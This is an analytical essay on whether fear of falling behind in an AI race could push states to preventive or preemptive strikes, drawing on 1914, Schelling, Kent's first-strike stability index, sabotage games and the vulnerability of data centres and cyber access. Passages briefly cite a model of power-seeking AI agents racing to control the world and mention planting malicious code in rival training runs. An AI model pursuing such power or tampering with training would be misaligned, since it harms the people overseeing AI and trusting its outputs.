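Germany is the most famous example of a state that feared being overtaken, but unlike the other two, it was never weak. In 1914 it had Europe's most powerful army and largest industrial economy. Its generals worried about Russia, which was recovering quickly from its defeat by Japan in 1905. A Russian program approved in 1914 would enlarge the peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917, and new railways built with French loans would bring Russian troops to the frontier faster.

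According to an account the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later wrote from memory, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Jagow recalled that Moltke thought Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a chance of winning. German war plans called for the army to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise, and then turn east. Faster Russian railways would have ruined that plan even if the Russian army had not grown.

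The plan failed within weeks. French and British troops stopped the Germans at the Marne in September 1914. Germany then fought on two fronts for most of the next four years and lost, and its monarchy collapsed.

Dale Copeland builds a general theory on cases like this one in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), which covers wars from ancient Greece to the Cold War. He argues that the state that starts a major war is usually a dominant military power that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. Such a state has much to lose by waiting and can still hope to win. Levy, another scholar of preventive war, calls this reasoning "better now than later" and says historians have found it behind many decisions for war.

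If Copeland is right, the state trailing in AI is not the one to worry about most, which agrees with the RAND finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In his theory, though, a declining state needs clear superiority only when there are several great powers, because it may then have to fight more than one of them. If it has a single serious rival, it may attack even when it is merely equal or somewhat weaker. The AI race between the United States and China looks more like a contest between two powers than Europe did in 1914.

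Historians still disagree about how much the fear of Russia explains the war. Some think Germany's leaders wanted a war, while others think several governments blundered into one. The timing also fits the preventive account poorly. Germany's best opportunity came in 1905, when defeat and revolution had weakened Russia, but Germany did not attack. In December 1912 Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better, but it did not begin for another year and a half.

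### What larger samples show

Case studies can show what leaders said to each other, but not how often fear of decline leads to war. One difficulty for statistical work is that leaders' decisions depend on the power they expect their rivals to have, while most data record the power those rivals actually had. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) addresses this with a model that forecasts each state's future chance of winning a war against another. It finds that when one state's forecast chance rises, the other becomes more likely to start a war, which supports the theory's basic prediction. But wars are so rare that the risk in any given year could still be small after a large proportional increase.

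Quek (2015) ran bargaining experiments and then compared the results with Japan's deliberations in 1941. The two matched, which suggests that the mechanism in the models isn't just an artefact of the mathematics, although the participants had much less at stake than Japan did.

These studies concern preventive wars. Preemptive wars, in which one side attacks because it expects to be attacked very soon, seem to be extremely rare. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) found that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 were mainly preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter argues that even frightened governments hold back because striking first can hurt them politically, for example by losing them the support of allies.

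There are two objections to this count. The first is that governments often have several motives at once, so the result depends heavily on which one a researcher treats as the main one. Reiter classifies Germany in 1914 as a preemptive attacker, while Copeland classifies it as a preventive one. Counts that combine the two kinds of war are much higher, at 19 to 33 percent of 79 major wars since Napoleon, depending on the coding rules. The second is that governments know such situations are dangerous and try to avoid them. If few wars begin this way because leaders are careful, the low count doesn't show that they could safely be less careful.

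Neither objection adds much support for the idea that frightened states often attack first. But China's intervention in Korea is on both Reiter's list and Paul's, so at least one weaker state has attacked a much stronger one mainly because it expected to be attacked next.

### The wars that did not happen

Japan, Pakistan and Germany are well known because they fought. Historians write much less about governments that noticed they were falling behind and did nothing, so these three cases can't show how often trailing states attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that fifty states watched a rival pull ahead and three attacked. A historian who studied only the three wars would find fear of decline in every case, but 6 percent of the states that fell behind would have attacked.

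The real figure is unknown because calculating it would require a list of all the states that thought they were falling behind, including those whose leaders never wrote this down. There were certainly many such states. Britain let the United States overtake it without a war, and most of the lagging states in later technological races also stayed at peace.

Even the states that eventually attacked had passed up earlier chances. Pakistan could have moved on Kashmir in the autumn of 1962, when the Indian army was losing to China, but it stayed out. Research that includes peaceful cases is therefore worth more than another study of Pearl Harbor. Paul partly does this by including wars that leaders considered and rejected, as does Lee by studying twelve power shifts, some of them peaceful.

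Studying only wars can also understate how often states are tempted to attack. A rising state that fears a preventive attack may slow its buildup or offer a settlement, and if this works, no war appears in the data. On balance, though, the famous cases almost certainly make war look more likely than it is, because only the attacks that happened have become standard examples.

Better data might not remove all the uncertainty. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article on the bargaining theory, argues that researchers may get good at predicting which states will have crises, but will probably still do little better than guess which of those crises will become wars.

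### What to look for in AI

Despite their differences, the three wars had four conditions in common. Each can be turned into a question about a trailing AI power.

1. Leaders had a date after which fighting would be hopeless, and they based it on things they could count, such as oil stocks, ships, arms deliveries and railways. Does the trailing government have such a date for AI? Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, while many people now expect AGI within a decade. Estimates that far apart make a poor deadline.

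2. The attacker had a temporary military advantage that it could use at once. Japan had more carriers in the Pacific, Pakistan had modern American tanks, and Germany could mobilise faster than Russia. What could the trailing power do to the leader's AI program this year that it could not do in three years' time?

3. Leaders had a plan for a quick opening campaign that would leave them in a much better position, even if they were vague about what came next. What would the trailing power have after the first week that the leader could not simply rebuild or take back? Japan and Pakistan wanted land, which an army can occupy. Nobody can occupy a delay in someone else's research.

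4. Waiting looked intolerable, or close to it. What do the trailing power's own leaders think would happen to their country if it came second? A cutoff of supplies can make the answer worse, as it did in Japan. But Japan's oil was gone once its ships had burned it, whereas a country that loses access to new chips can go on using the ones it has.

The belief that war was inevitable is missing from the list because Ayub didn't share it. That belief is still worth looking for, because it did much to push Japan into a war its own admirals expected to lose.

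A trailing power could meet all four conditions and remain at peace, as some states in the past very likely did. Because the conditions come from wars that happened, they are better for identifying cases where an attack is unlikely than for predicting one. A government with no date in mind, or no idea what it would gain from the first week of fighting, is in a very different position from Japan in the autumn of 1941.

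## How fear of being struck first can itself cause a strike

Japan, Pakistan and Germany went to war because their leaders disliked the future they expected under peace. Two governments that would both be content with peace can also go to war if each suspects the other is about to attack.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and finds an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder will shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and so on, until each man has a reason to fire in self-defence. Thomas Schelling, an economist who became one of the most influential nuclear strategists of the Cold War, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He thought that perhaps the main reason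 either superpower had to start a total war was "the fear of being a poor second for not going first".

A trailing AI power that expects a disabling attack could have reason to strike first, even if it doesn't want to stop the leader's program.

### How sure a state must be

Suppose that striking first costs a state F, whatever its rival does, and that suffering a first strike costs it S. If both sides wait, neither loses anything. Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack if it waits. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × S, while striking has a certain cost of F. The state does better by striking when

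p × S > F, or p > F/S.

F includes the price of the missiles, the damage the rival can do in return with whatever survives, and the trade and allies the attacker loses.

If S is 100 and F is 60, the state should strike only if it is more than 60 percent sure that an attack is coming. If it then acquires a weapon that can destroy most of its rival's retaliatory forces, and F falls to 20, the threshold drops to 20 percent. A 25 percent suspicion, which was too low before, is now a reason to attack, even though the state is no more hostile and its rival has done nothing new.

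A trailing power may also have no reason to strike first even when it is certain it will be attacked. Suppose it fears a cyberattack that would set its AI program back by a year, a loss of 30, while striking first would start a war, a loss of 60. Even if it knew the cyberattack was coming, it would lose less by not striking first.

Schelling's own calculation is more general, because the loss from attacking can depend on what the other side does. He compares the mistake of attacking a rival that would not have attacked with the mistake of waiting for one that would. A state should wait as long as the odds of an attack are lower than the loss from the first mistake divided by the loss from the second. With S at 100 and F at 60, attacking a peaceful rival loses 60, and waiting for a hostile one loses an extra 40. The threshold is therefore odds of 60 to 40, which is a probability of 0.6, as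 before.

### Whether fear feeds on itself

People often imagine that the fear of being struck first grows by itself, as each side's fear makes the other more afraid. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND paper, examines whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their situation.

He found that when each player simply chooses the better option, fear either adds nothing to the original risk of war or makes war certain. Each government has some chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to fear, such as a mistake, irrationality or a real preference for war. Suppose both governments know that this chance is 10 percent on each side, and each would strike out of fear only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 60 percent. Neither does, because each can see that the other has no reason to strike out of fear, and the risk from each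 side stays at 10 percent. But if one side's chance were 65 percent, the other would strike to forestall an attack. The first side would expect this and strike too, even if it had been content to wait.

Because this result is all-or-nothing, the level of the threshold matters a lot. Many governments have been 20 percent sure that a rival was about to attack, but few are ever as sure as 60 percent.

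In an AI race, much of that original suspicion would probably come from the leader's motive to attack before it is overtaken. If the trailing power puts the chance of such an attack at 25 percent, it will wait if its threshold is 60 percent and strike if its threshold is 20 percent. So one side's wish to prevent a shift in power can lead the other to strike preemptively. Open threats can also raise the trailing power's estimate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to the MAIM thesis partly on the ground that threats to strike rival AI programs would be profoundly destabilising.

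Schelling did find ways for fear to build up gradually, but they require something more than two calculating players. One is nervousness. Suppose each side's chance of striking by mistake is 5 percent when calm, plus half the chance it sees of the other side striking. Both chances settle at 10 percent, because 10 is 5 plus half of 10. If each side adds four-fifths of the other's chance, they settle at 25 percent. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising. At 25 percent, a state with a threshold of 60 percent would still wait, but one with a threshold of 20 percent would attack deliberately.

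Members of a cabinet may disagree about how much danger justifies attacking first. As the danger grows, more of them favour attacking, and the outcome may depend on who takes part in the decision. Whoever runs a warning system must also decide how much evidence of an attack is enough to respond. A frightened government demands less, which makes it more likely to respond to a false alarm, and its rival then has reason to demand less too. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but the agreement would be hard to enforce because neither can observe how long the other would wait in an emergency.

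Schelling's analysis implies that a state can be safer if it is less able to carry out a surprise attack. A rival that knows the state would gain little by striking first has less reason to strike out of fear. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on the vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

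### When going first makes a difference

A state is strongly tempted to strike preemptively only if going first would greatly reduce the damage it suffers. Schelling illustrates this with the gunfights in Westerns. Either man can kill the other with a revolver, but only the one who shoots first is likely to survive. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain much by drawing first.

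Second-strike capability is the ability to survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Schelling argues that a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's second-strike capability. Counting weapons can therefore mislead. In his example, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving. This reasoning may not apply to many AI assets, since a state that fears losing a data centre rarely has to use it first.

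Glenn Kent, a retired American air force general at RAND, tried to measure the temptation to strike first. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as the condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. It compares how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike. In 1989 Kent and David Thaler turned this comparison into an index in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*.

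Kent explains the index in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008. The cost of a nuclear war to either side is

cost = damage to oneself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the enemy),

where damage is the share destroyed of everything a country values. The second term counts as a cost because each side also wants to hurt the other. Kent multiplied it by 0.3 on the assumption that governments care more about limiting the damage to their own country. The stability index is then

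(cost of going first ÷ cost of going second) for the United States × the same ratio for the Soviet Union.

An index of 1 means that neither side gains by going first. It falls to 0 if either side could avoid all cost by striking first.

Suppose the two sides are identical, and whichever strikes second suffers 80 percent damage. If both sides' forces are easy to destroy, the side that strikes first might suffer only 30 percent. If their forces are well protected, it might suffer 70 percent.

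| Forces | Cost of going first | Cost of going second | Ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to destroy | 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.36 | 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 1.01 | 0.356 | 0.13 |
| Well protected | 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.76 | 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.89 | 0.854 | 0.73 |

Each ratio is the threshold F/S from the simpler calculation, and the index is the product of the two sides' thresholds. Either side should strike once it is about 36 percent sure the other will attack if forces are vulnerable, but only once it is about 85 percent sure if they are protected.

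The index alone may not show which side is tempted to strike. If a leader had a threshold of 0.2 and a trailing power had one of 0.9, the index would be 0.18. It would be about the same for two equal powers with thresholds of 0.42 each, although in the first case only the leader is likely to strike out of fear.

#### What the nuclear calculations found

Kent and colleagues concluded that American and Soviet forces in 1988 were not unduly unstable. They also found that cutting the number of weapons alone would help little and might make matters worse, because the types of weapons and how they were based mattered more than the total.

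Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a nationwide missile defence on either side would generally make a first strike more tempting. In his memoir for RAND, Kent describes a hypothetical case in which each side can shoot down 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first, it destroys enough American missiles on the ground to leave only 3,800 warheads for retaliation, and its defences stop them all. If the United States strikes first, its attack fails, and 3,200 Soviet warheads get through in return. The Soviet Union can therefore escape damage from ballistic missiles, but only by striking first.

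The danger was greatest at middling levels of defence, when each side could cope with a weakened counterattack but not with a full one. Partial defences against AI-driven cyberattacks might well have the same effect. The situation stayed fairly stable when only one side had strong defences, because the other side would suffer terribly whether it struck first or second and so had little to gain by going first. A very weak trailing power may be in the same position, with plenty to fear but no way to protect itself by striking first.

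Kent also recalls that his team found, but chose not to emphasise, that some kinds of cheating on arms control treaties could make a first strike less likely. If each side knew that the other had hidden extra missiles but didn't know where, neither could expect to destroy them all. An AI program with secret backup sites might be safer for the same reason. But given Debs and Monteiro's point about secret arming, a hidden data centre could make a preemptive strike less attractive and a preventive one more attractive.

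#### How far to trust the index

The numbers depend on analytical choices that facts about the missiles can't settle. *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997) notes that damage to oneself and damage to the enemy fall on different parties, so there is no formally sound way to add them together. Analysts could also subtract the cost of going first from the cost of going second instead of dividing one by the other, or look only at the cost of going second. Canavan reports that the ratio and the difference generally give similar results, but that the cost of going second alone, a measure some Russian analysts used, gives very different ones. Kent normally used his index to compare one set of forces with another and drew no conclusions from the absolute score.

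Kent also left out much of what can go wrong in a crisis, such as stress, bad information and misjudged intentions, because he didn't think anyone could quantify them. In another RAND study, *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), Davis tried to model the decision-makers themselves, who might strike out of desperation or fatalism without calculating that it would give them an advantage.

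Other countries complicate the calculation further. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* extends the analysis to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they might form. Schelling mentions a danger that the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns had studied, that a mischievous third party might provoke a war between two suspicious rivals with an attack that either could blame on the other. Cyberattacks would suit this purpose well because it is often hard to identify who launched them.

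### A race between attack and defence

The nuclear models assume that both sides already have their weapons. In an AI race, one side may acquire a decisive capability weeks or months before the other, so the order of events matters.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini modelled such a situation between AI agents rather than states, to find out whether one of several power-seeking agents would end up controlling the world. In their lag-attack-defence model, one agent becomes able to plan an attack or a defence, and a second agent becomes able to do the same after a lag. An attack permanently disables any rival that hasn't yet put its defences in place.

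Count the days from the moment the first agent, the leader, is ready to begin. If it starts to prepare an attack at once, it can strike when the attack time is up. The second agent, the laggard, can have its defences ready only after the lag and the defence time have both passed. So the leader's attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time.

The laggard can't start preparing an attack until the lag is over, and it has to strike before the leader has finished its own defences. Its attack succeeds only if

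attack time + lag < defence time.

Suppose that an attack takes 10 days to prepare and a defence takes 30. If the laggard is 15 days behind the leader, it can strike on day 25, five days before the leader's defences are ready. If it is 25 days behind, it can't strike until day 35, which is too late. The leader's attack would succeed in both cases. The laggard can strike in time only if its lag is under 20 days, the difference between the defence and attack times. If the times are reversed, so that an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, the laggard can never win by attacking, but it is safe from the leader's attack if its lag is under 20 days.

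| Attack time | Defence time | Lag | Leader's attack | Laggard's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 days | 15 days | Succeeds (10 < 45) | Succeeds (25 < 30) |
| 10 days | 30 days | 25 days | Succeeds (10 < 55) | Fails (35 > 30) |
| 30 days | 10 days | 15 days | Fails (30 > 25) | Fails (45 > 10) |
| 30 days | 10 days | 25 days | Succeeds (30 < 35) | Fails (55 > 10) |

The laggard is in a poor position even in the first row, because the leader could strike on day 10, five days before the laggard can begin to prepare anything. The laggard's attack works only if the leader has decided not to attack, and preparing it takes time away from defence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore expect laggards usually to defend themselves. They expect leaders to attack in almost every case, unless failure would carry a heavy penalty. If neither agent knew which of them was ahead, both would have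 more reason to defend, because either might be caught unprepared.

#### Applying the model to states

The biggest difference is that the loser of an attack in the model is permanently eliminated, while a state can survive the loss of its AI program. Even with its data centres in ruins, it still has an army and perhaps nuclear weapons, and it can rebuild. A leader that attacks successfully may therefore suffer the sort of penalty that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini associate with a failed attack, so their prediction that leaders will attack applies poorly to states.

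An AI agent can't attack anyone before it exists, but a trailing power may have had missiles, saboteurs and hackers for decades. Its lag in AI delays only the attacks that rely on its own advanced AI. A longer lag takes away its chance to beat the leader at cyberwarfare with that AI, but doesn't stop it from trying a cruder attack. If it could prepare a missile strike in 10 days and the leader needed 30 days to protect its data centres, a lag of 25 days would make no difference.

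A government can also prepare its defences years before anyone builds AGI, by burying power lines, moving researchers and copying model weights to other sites. If the leader has done so, its defences may be ready before the trailing power has an opportunity to strike.

The model also gives both sides the same attack and defence times. In practice, a leader with better AI might do both faster. If the leader cut its defence time from 30 days to 20, a laggard that was more than 10 days behind and needed 10 days to attack would have no chance.

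Finally, the lag between states can change. A trailing power that is 15 days behind and expects to be 25 days behind next year can foresee losing its option to strike. It may then consider striking even if it doesn't expect the leader to attack. This preventive motive appears in the timing model even when the size of each side's forces stays the same.

### What each side would gain from sabotage

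All these calculations depend on what the two governments want, and researchers who model AI races have assumed quite different things about this.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, models the United States and China as two players. It starts with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Root's version, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other.

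Some invented payoffs show what this assumes. Each number is what a government gets, depending on what it does and what its rival does:

| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a government gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from restraint. If the rival sabotages, it gets 2 and 1. Sabotage is better by 1 in both cases, so both governments choose it and get 2 each, though both would get 3 if both held back. Fear plays no part in this result, because each government would sabotage even a rival it trusted completely.

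If the 4 were 2.5 instead, a government would gain less by sabotaging a peaceful rival than by leaving it alone, perhaps because it expected to be caught or to lose valuable trade. Restraint is then the better choice as long as the rival's chance of sabotaging is below one third. This is much closer to Schelling's burglar, because each side attacks only if it is suspicious enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is this kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, two assumptions might persuade the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that the same assumptions also imply that a race would raise the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI. A government that took those risks seriously would prefer mutual restraint to winning.

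The disagreement is largely about how valuable it is to sabotage a rival that is holding back. A government that expects AGI to bring lasting supremacy, and thinks it can keep its AI under control, would rate that value high, while one that expects retaliation or a disastrous accident would rate it low. This value may also change during a crisis. Schelling shows that if both sides become likely enough to attack for reasons of their own, a game that rewarded trust can turn into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather attack than hope for peace.

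Root adds three complications, each of which makes the rivalry more intense and less stable: "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of the game, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Repeated rounds are normally a way out of a prisoner's dilemma, because players who will meet again can punish each other for cheating and so may learn to cooperate. They help less if one player might soon win outright, because the loser could no longer punish the winner. The possibility of a preemptive strike gives governments a reason to hurry, since one that plans to sabotage its rival anyway may lose its chance by waiting.

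In the last version of the game, Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as the misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, and AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation, because a government gains less from damaging its rival if both are heading for the same disaster. But a trailing power that thinks the leader sees those dangers differently has reason to expect sabotage, even if it would prefer restraint itself.

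## Why data centres, models and researchers rarely have to be used before they are lost

Nuclear strategists worried about frightened governments largely because a missile does no damage until someone fires it, and an enemy that attacks first may destroy it before then. This creates use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the temptation to use a weapon or capability now because the enemy may soon destroy it. BASIC, a think tank that works on nuclear disarmament, describes the standard case, in which a country in a confrontation with the United States fears a strike on its missiles and feels that it must launch them immediately.

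Fast missiles made it easier to strike preemptively. When the US Air Force began to deploy long-range missiles in the late 1950s, it wanted a force it could launch within minutes. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, this speed supported ideas of attacking first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was imminent. The first joint American nuclear war plan, which President Dwight Eisenhower approved in 1960, included options for both striking first and retaliating.

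The United States and the Soviet Union later kept missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, notes that a leader would have only minutes to decide and could not recall a missile after launch. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* points out that the United States would respond to a real attack anyway. The option to launch early therefore makes a nuclear response more likely only when the alarm is false.

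Very little in an AI program works like a missile in a silo.

### Weapons and means of production

If a state has 100 missiles and expects 10 to survive an attack, it can use ten times as many by firing immediately as by waiting. It gives up nothing by firing the other 90, because the attack would have destroyed them.

A data centre is a means of production, so its value comes from continuing to run. Suppose one does a unit of useful work a month and its owner expects an enemy to destroy it in three months. The owner can still get three units of work out of it, and attacking the enemy adds nothing to that total unless it prevents or delays the enemy's attack. A farmer who expects soldiers to seize the barn next week brings in the harvest early and hides some seed. The data centre's owner can likewise finish work, copy files and move whatever can be moved.

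These precautions also do little harm when the alarm is false. A developer that pauses a training run and makes extra backups loses perhaps a few days of computing.

A trailing state could still save its data centre by striking first if it destroyed whatever the leader was going to attack with. That would usually mean aircraft, submarines or teams of hackers, and only rarely the leader's own data centres. Each side's nuclear missiles, by contrast, were a large part of the threat to the other side's missiles, so firing at them could reduce the damage. The closest parallel in AI would be a leader that planned to run a cyberattack with AI models housed at a few sites. Destroying those sites might weaken the attack, but running a model for one operation takes far less computing than training it did, so the leader could probably run the same attack from somewhere else.

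War would also put the data centre in greater danger, because large AI sites are easy to find. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite pictures to study a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They identified the buildings that probably hold AI chips by the cooling equipment on the roofs. A government that sees a one-in-four chance of losing such a site in peacetime might be almost certain to lose it in a war it started.

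### Data centres and chips

The owner of a wrecked data centre cannot restore it from a backup and has to build another. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long developers wait for new computing capacity, and the same estimates give a rough idea of how long replacement would take:

| What the owner needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips, bought from a supplier | About 6 months |
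| A data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre, or a power plant to supply it | 2–3 years |
| More capacity at an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Construction times for data centres vary widely. The American company xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while the slowest site covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* takes 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large power station.

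A trailing power may have to wait longer for chips than these figures suggest. Export controls keep China from freely buying the best chips, and according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as its American competitor Nvidia in 2026. Much of the shortage comes from a lack of advanced memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. China has plenty of electricity, so a Chinese developer that lost a large site would probably find it easier to power a new one than to get the chips for it.

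Scarce chips are worth protecting, and trucks can take them to safety, but chips in a warehouse compute nothing and become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If the world's total stock grows at a similar rate, chips stored for nine months will lose half their share of the world's computing power. Dispersing chips among many smaller sites keeps them working but makes training harder, because chips working on a single model have to exchange data constantly.

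The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 offer some evidence of what survives an attack. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later, Amazon's sites in Bahrain were still effectively offline, and the company had given up on restoring data that customers kept only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates. Yet most customers were running again in other regions, from backups or from data that they could still copy.

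This helps anyone who owns files, but it helps less with training a large model, which would need tens of thousands of free chips elsewhere and might find none. Some chips may be available for now. Epoch AI finds that the top AI laboratories leave a lot of the world's AI computing to other users, and a government could order some of those users to give up their chips. Epoch also expects that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, which would shrink this reserve.

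### Weights, methods and people

Model weights are the easiest part of an AI program to save. A few hard drives in a safe elsewhere can preserve them even if every building the developer owns is destroyed. Some Chinese developers publish their weights, so copies exist on computers around the world that an attack on China would not reach. Each extra copy of a secret model, though, gives spies another chance to steal it.

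Backups help less against tampering. IAPS suggests that China might plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be unable to trust its own models for sensitive work. The United States could do the same to China, and attacking the United States would not remove the tampering from China's models. A copy made after the tampering would be as suspect as the original, so a careful developer keeps older versions and may have to retrain from one of them.

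Weights are also of little use without chips to run them. IAPS raises the possibility that China's shortage of compute would keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. A country that saved its weights but lost most of its hardware would be in a similar position.

Algorithmic knowledge, the methods that let a developer build a better model with the same chips, is harder still to destroy. It exists in code, in notes and in the memories of everyone who worked on the project. Much of it eventually reaches competitors through publication or when people change jobs. If a bomb killed some of the people who know a method, the others would still know it.

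Researchers are the hardest loss to replace, because nobody can copy them and training one takes most of a decade. IAPS includes frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers in its list of possible attacks on a rival's program. A government that feared this could protect its best scientists without attacking anyone. It could move them, conceal their names or spread them across several buildings. The program might even lose more researchers to a war than to assassins, if people left the country or the army called them up.

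As AI systems take over more of the research, some of the researchers' expertise moves into model weights, which are easy to copy. Losing a team would then matter less, and losing the chips would matter more.

### When an attack interrupts a training run

Developers save their progress at regular intervals during a training run, so that an equipment failure doesn't send them back to the beginning. If an attack destroyed the site months into a run, possibly before the model was useful, they would lose the machines but only the work done since the last saved copy.

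A developer with ten days left in a 90-day training run can finish it if it expects an attack in two weeks. If it expects one tomorrow, it can send the latest copy of the model to another site. A site with half as many chips would need about 20 days to finish the run, and one with a tenth as many would need about 100. Both figures would be somewhat higher in practice, because the engineers would have to adapt the run to different equipment. The damage therefore depends mainly on how much computing power the developer has left.

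A developer that expects to lose its machines is under pressure to finish its model sooner, rather than to attack the leader. It may skip tests, or release the model before anyone understands how it behaves. This could be dangerous for everyone, and it could alarm a leader that sees the trailing program suddenly speed up.

### Secret access that may soon close

The strongest case for use-it-or-lose-it pressure in an AI race concerns the trailing power's ability to damage the leader's program. The trailing power's hackers might spend two years getting into the computers that control power and cooling at the leader's data centres, then lose their access and the value of that work if the leader discovers them. Like a missile, the access does damage only when someone uses it, and the enemy can take it away before then.

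Access to an adversary's networks is also hard to replace quickly. An article in War on the Rocks on American cyber forces recommends maintaining continuous access, because a force without it would have to start from nothing in a crisis. A state that lost its access just before a confrontation might not regain it before the confrontation ended.

How much this adds to the temptation to strike depends on how quickly the access is likely to close. Suppose the trailing power thinks the leader will attack in six months with probability q. If the leader will attack, using the access is worth 100 to the trailing power, now or later. If the leader won't attack, using it starts a needless conflict that leaves the trailing power 60 worse off. Let s be the chance that the access is still open in six months.

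Using it now is worth 100q − 60(1 − q). Waiting is worth 100qs, because the trailing power will use the access only if the attack comes and the way in is still open. Using it now is better when

q > 60 ÷ (160 − 100s).

| Chance each month that the access closes | Chance it is still open after six months | Use it now if an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Never better than waiting |
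| 2% | 89% | 84% |
| 10% | 53% | 56% |
| 30% | 12% | 40% |
| Certain to close | 0% | 38% |

A trailing power whose access will last has no reason to hurry. If it is likely to lose that access, it needs less than half as much suspicion of an attack to justify a strike. But even a state that is sure to lose its access should let it lapse rather than strike if it puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent. If that state has an even chance of finding another way in, the last threshold in the table rises back to about 55 percent.

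The figures are invented, but research on cyberweapons describes the same conflict of motives. Lidestri (2022), in *Incorporating Perishability and Obsolescence into Cyberweapon Scheduling*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, considers weapons that exploit flaws in software. An attacker has a reason to use such a weapon soon, because the software's maker may fix the flaw first, but also a reason to save it for an occasion that matters, because using the flaw tends to shorten its life. Lidestri studied four years of flaws in operating systems and found that their lifetimes varied widely, so a planner's decision depends a good deal on how much risk they will accept. *A Matter of Time*, an article on the temporary nature of cyberweapons, adds that a weapon's lifespan depends on the attacker and the defender as well as on the flaw.

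Discovery doesn't necessarily end the access at once. Healey (2023) argues in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing* that an exposed capability fades over weeks or years. Programmers needed two weeks to develop fixes for Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, and nearly a year later about a quarter or more of downloads still contained vulnerable versions. Three months after investigators uncovered a large Russian intrusion into American government networks in late 2020, officials could say only that they had "largely" removed it. A state whose access has just been discovered may therefore have some time to think, unlike a missile commander under attack.

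Healey finds that cyber capabilities, once exposed, lose their effectiveness fastest against a narrow, well-defended target. A leading AI laboratory is likely to be such a target, but an electricity company that supplies its data centres may be much slower to find and remove intruders. After its intrusions are discovered, the trailing power might keep its access to the laboratory's own computers for days and to the local grid for months.

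#### How AI changes the timing

Blake, an executive at the data security company Cohesity, reports in the opinion piece *The vulnerability crisis* that attackers now use AI to work out what a newly released fix repairs and start looking for unprotected computers within a day. Five months earlier, this took four days. Very few organisations can install a fix that fast. Cohesity sells protection against such attacks, but the claim is plausible given how good AI has become at writing and analysing code.

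Once a fix is released, a state that has secretly been using the flaw has only a few days before careful defenders are safe and other attackers know about it too. The temptation to use it is strongest then. But the same tools can help the state's hackers find a replacement, and they have less need of a secret flaw if they can attack slow defenders with a known one.

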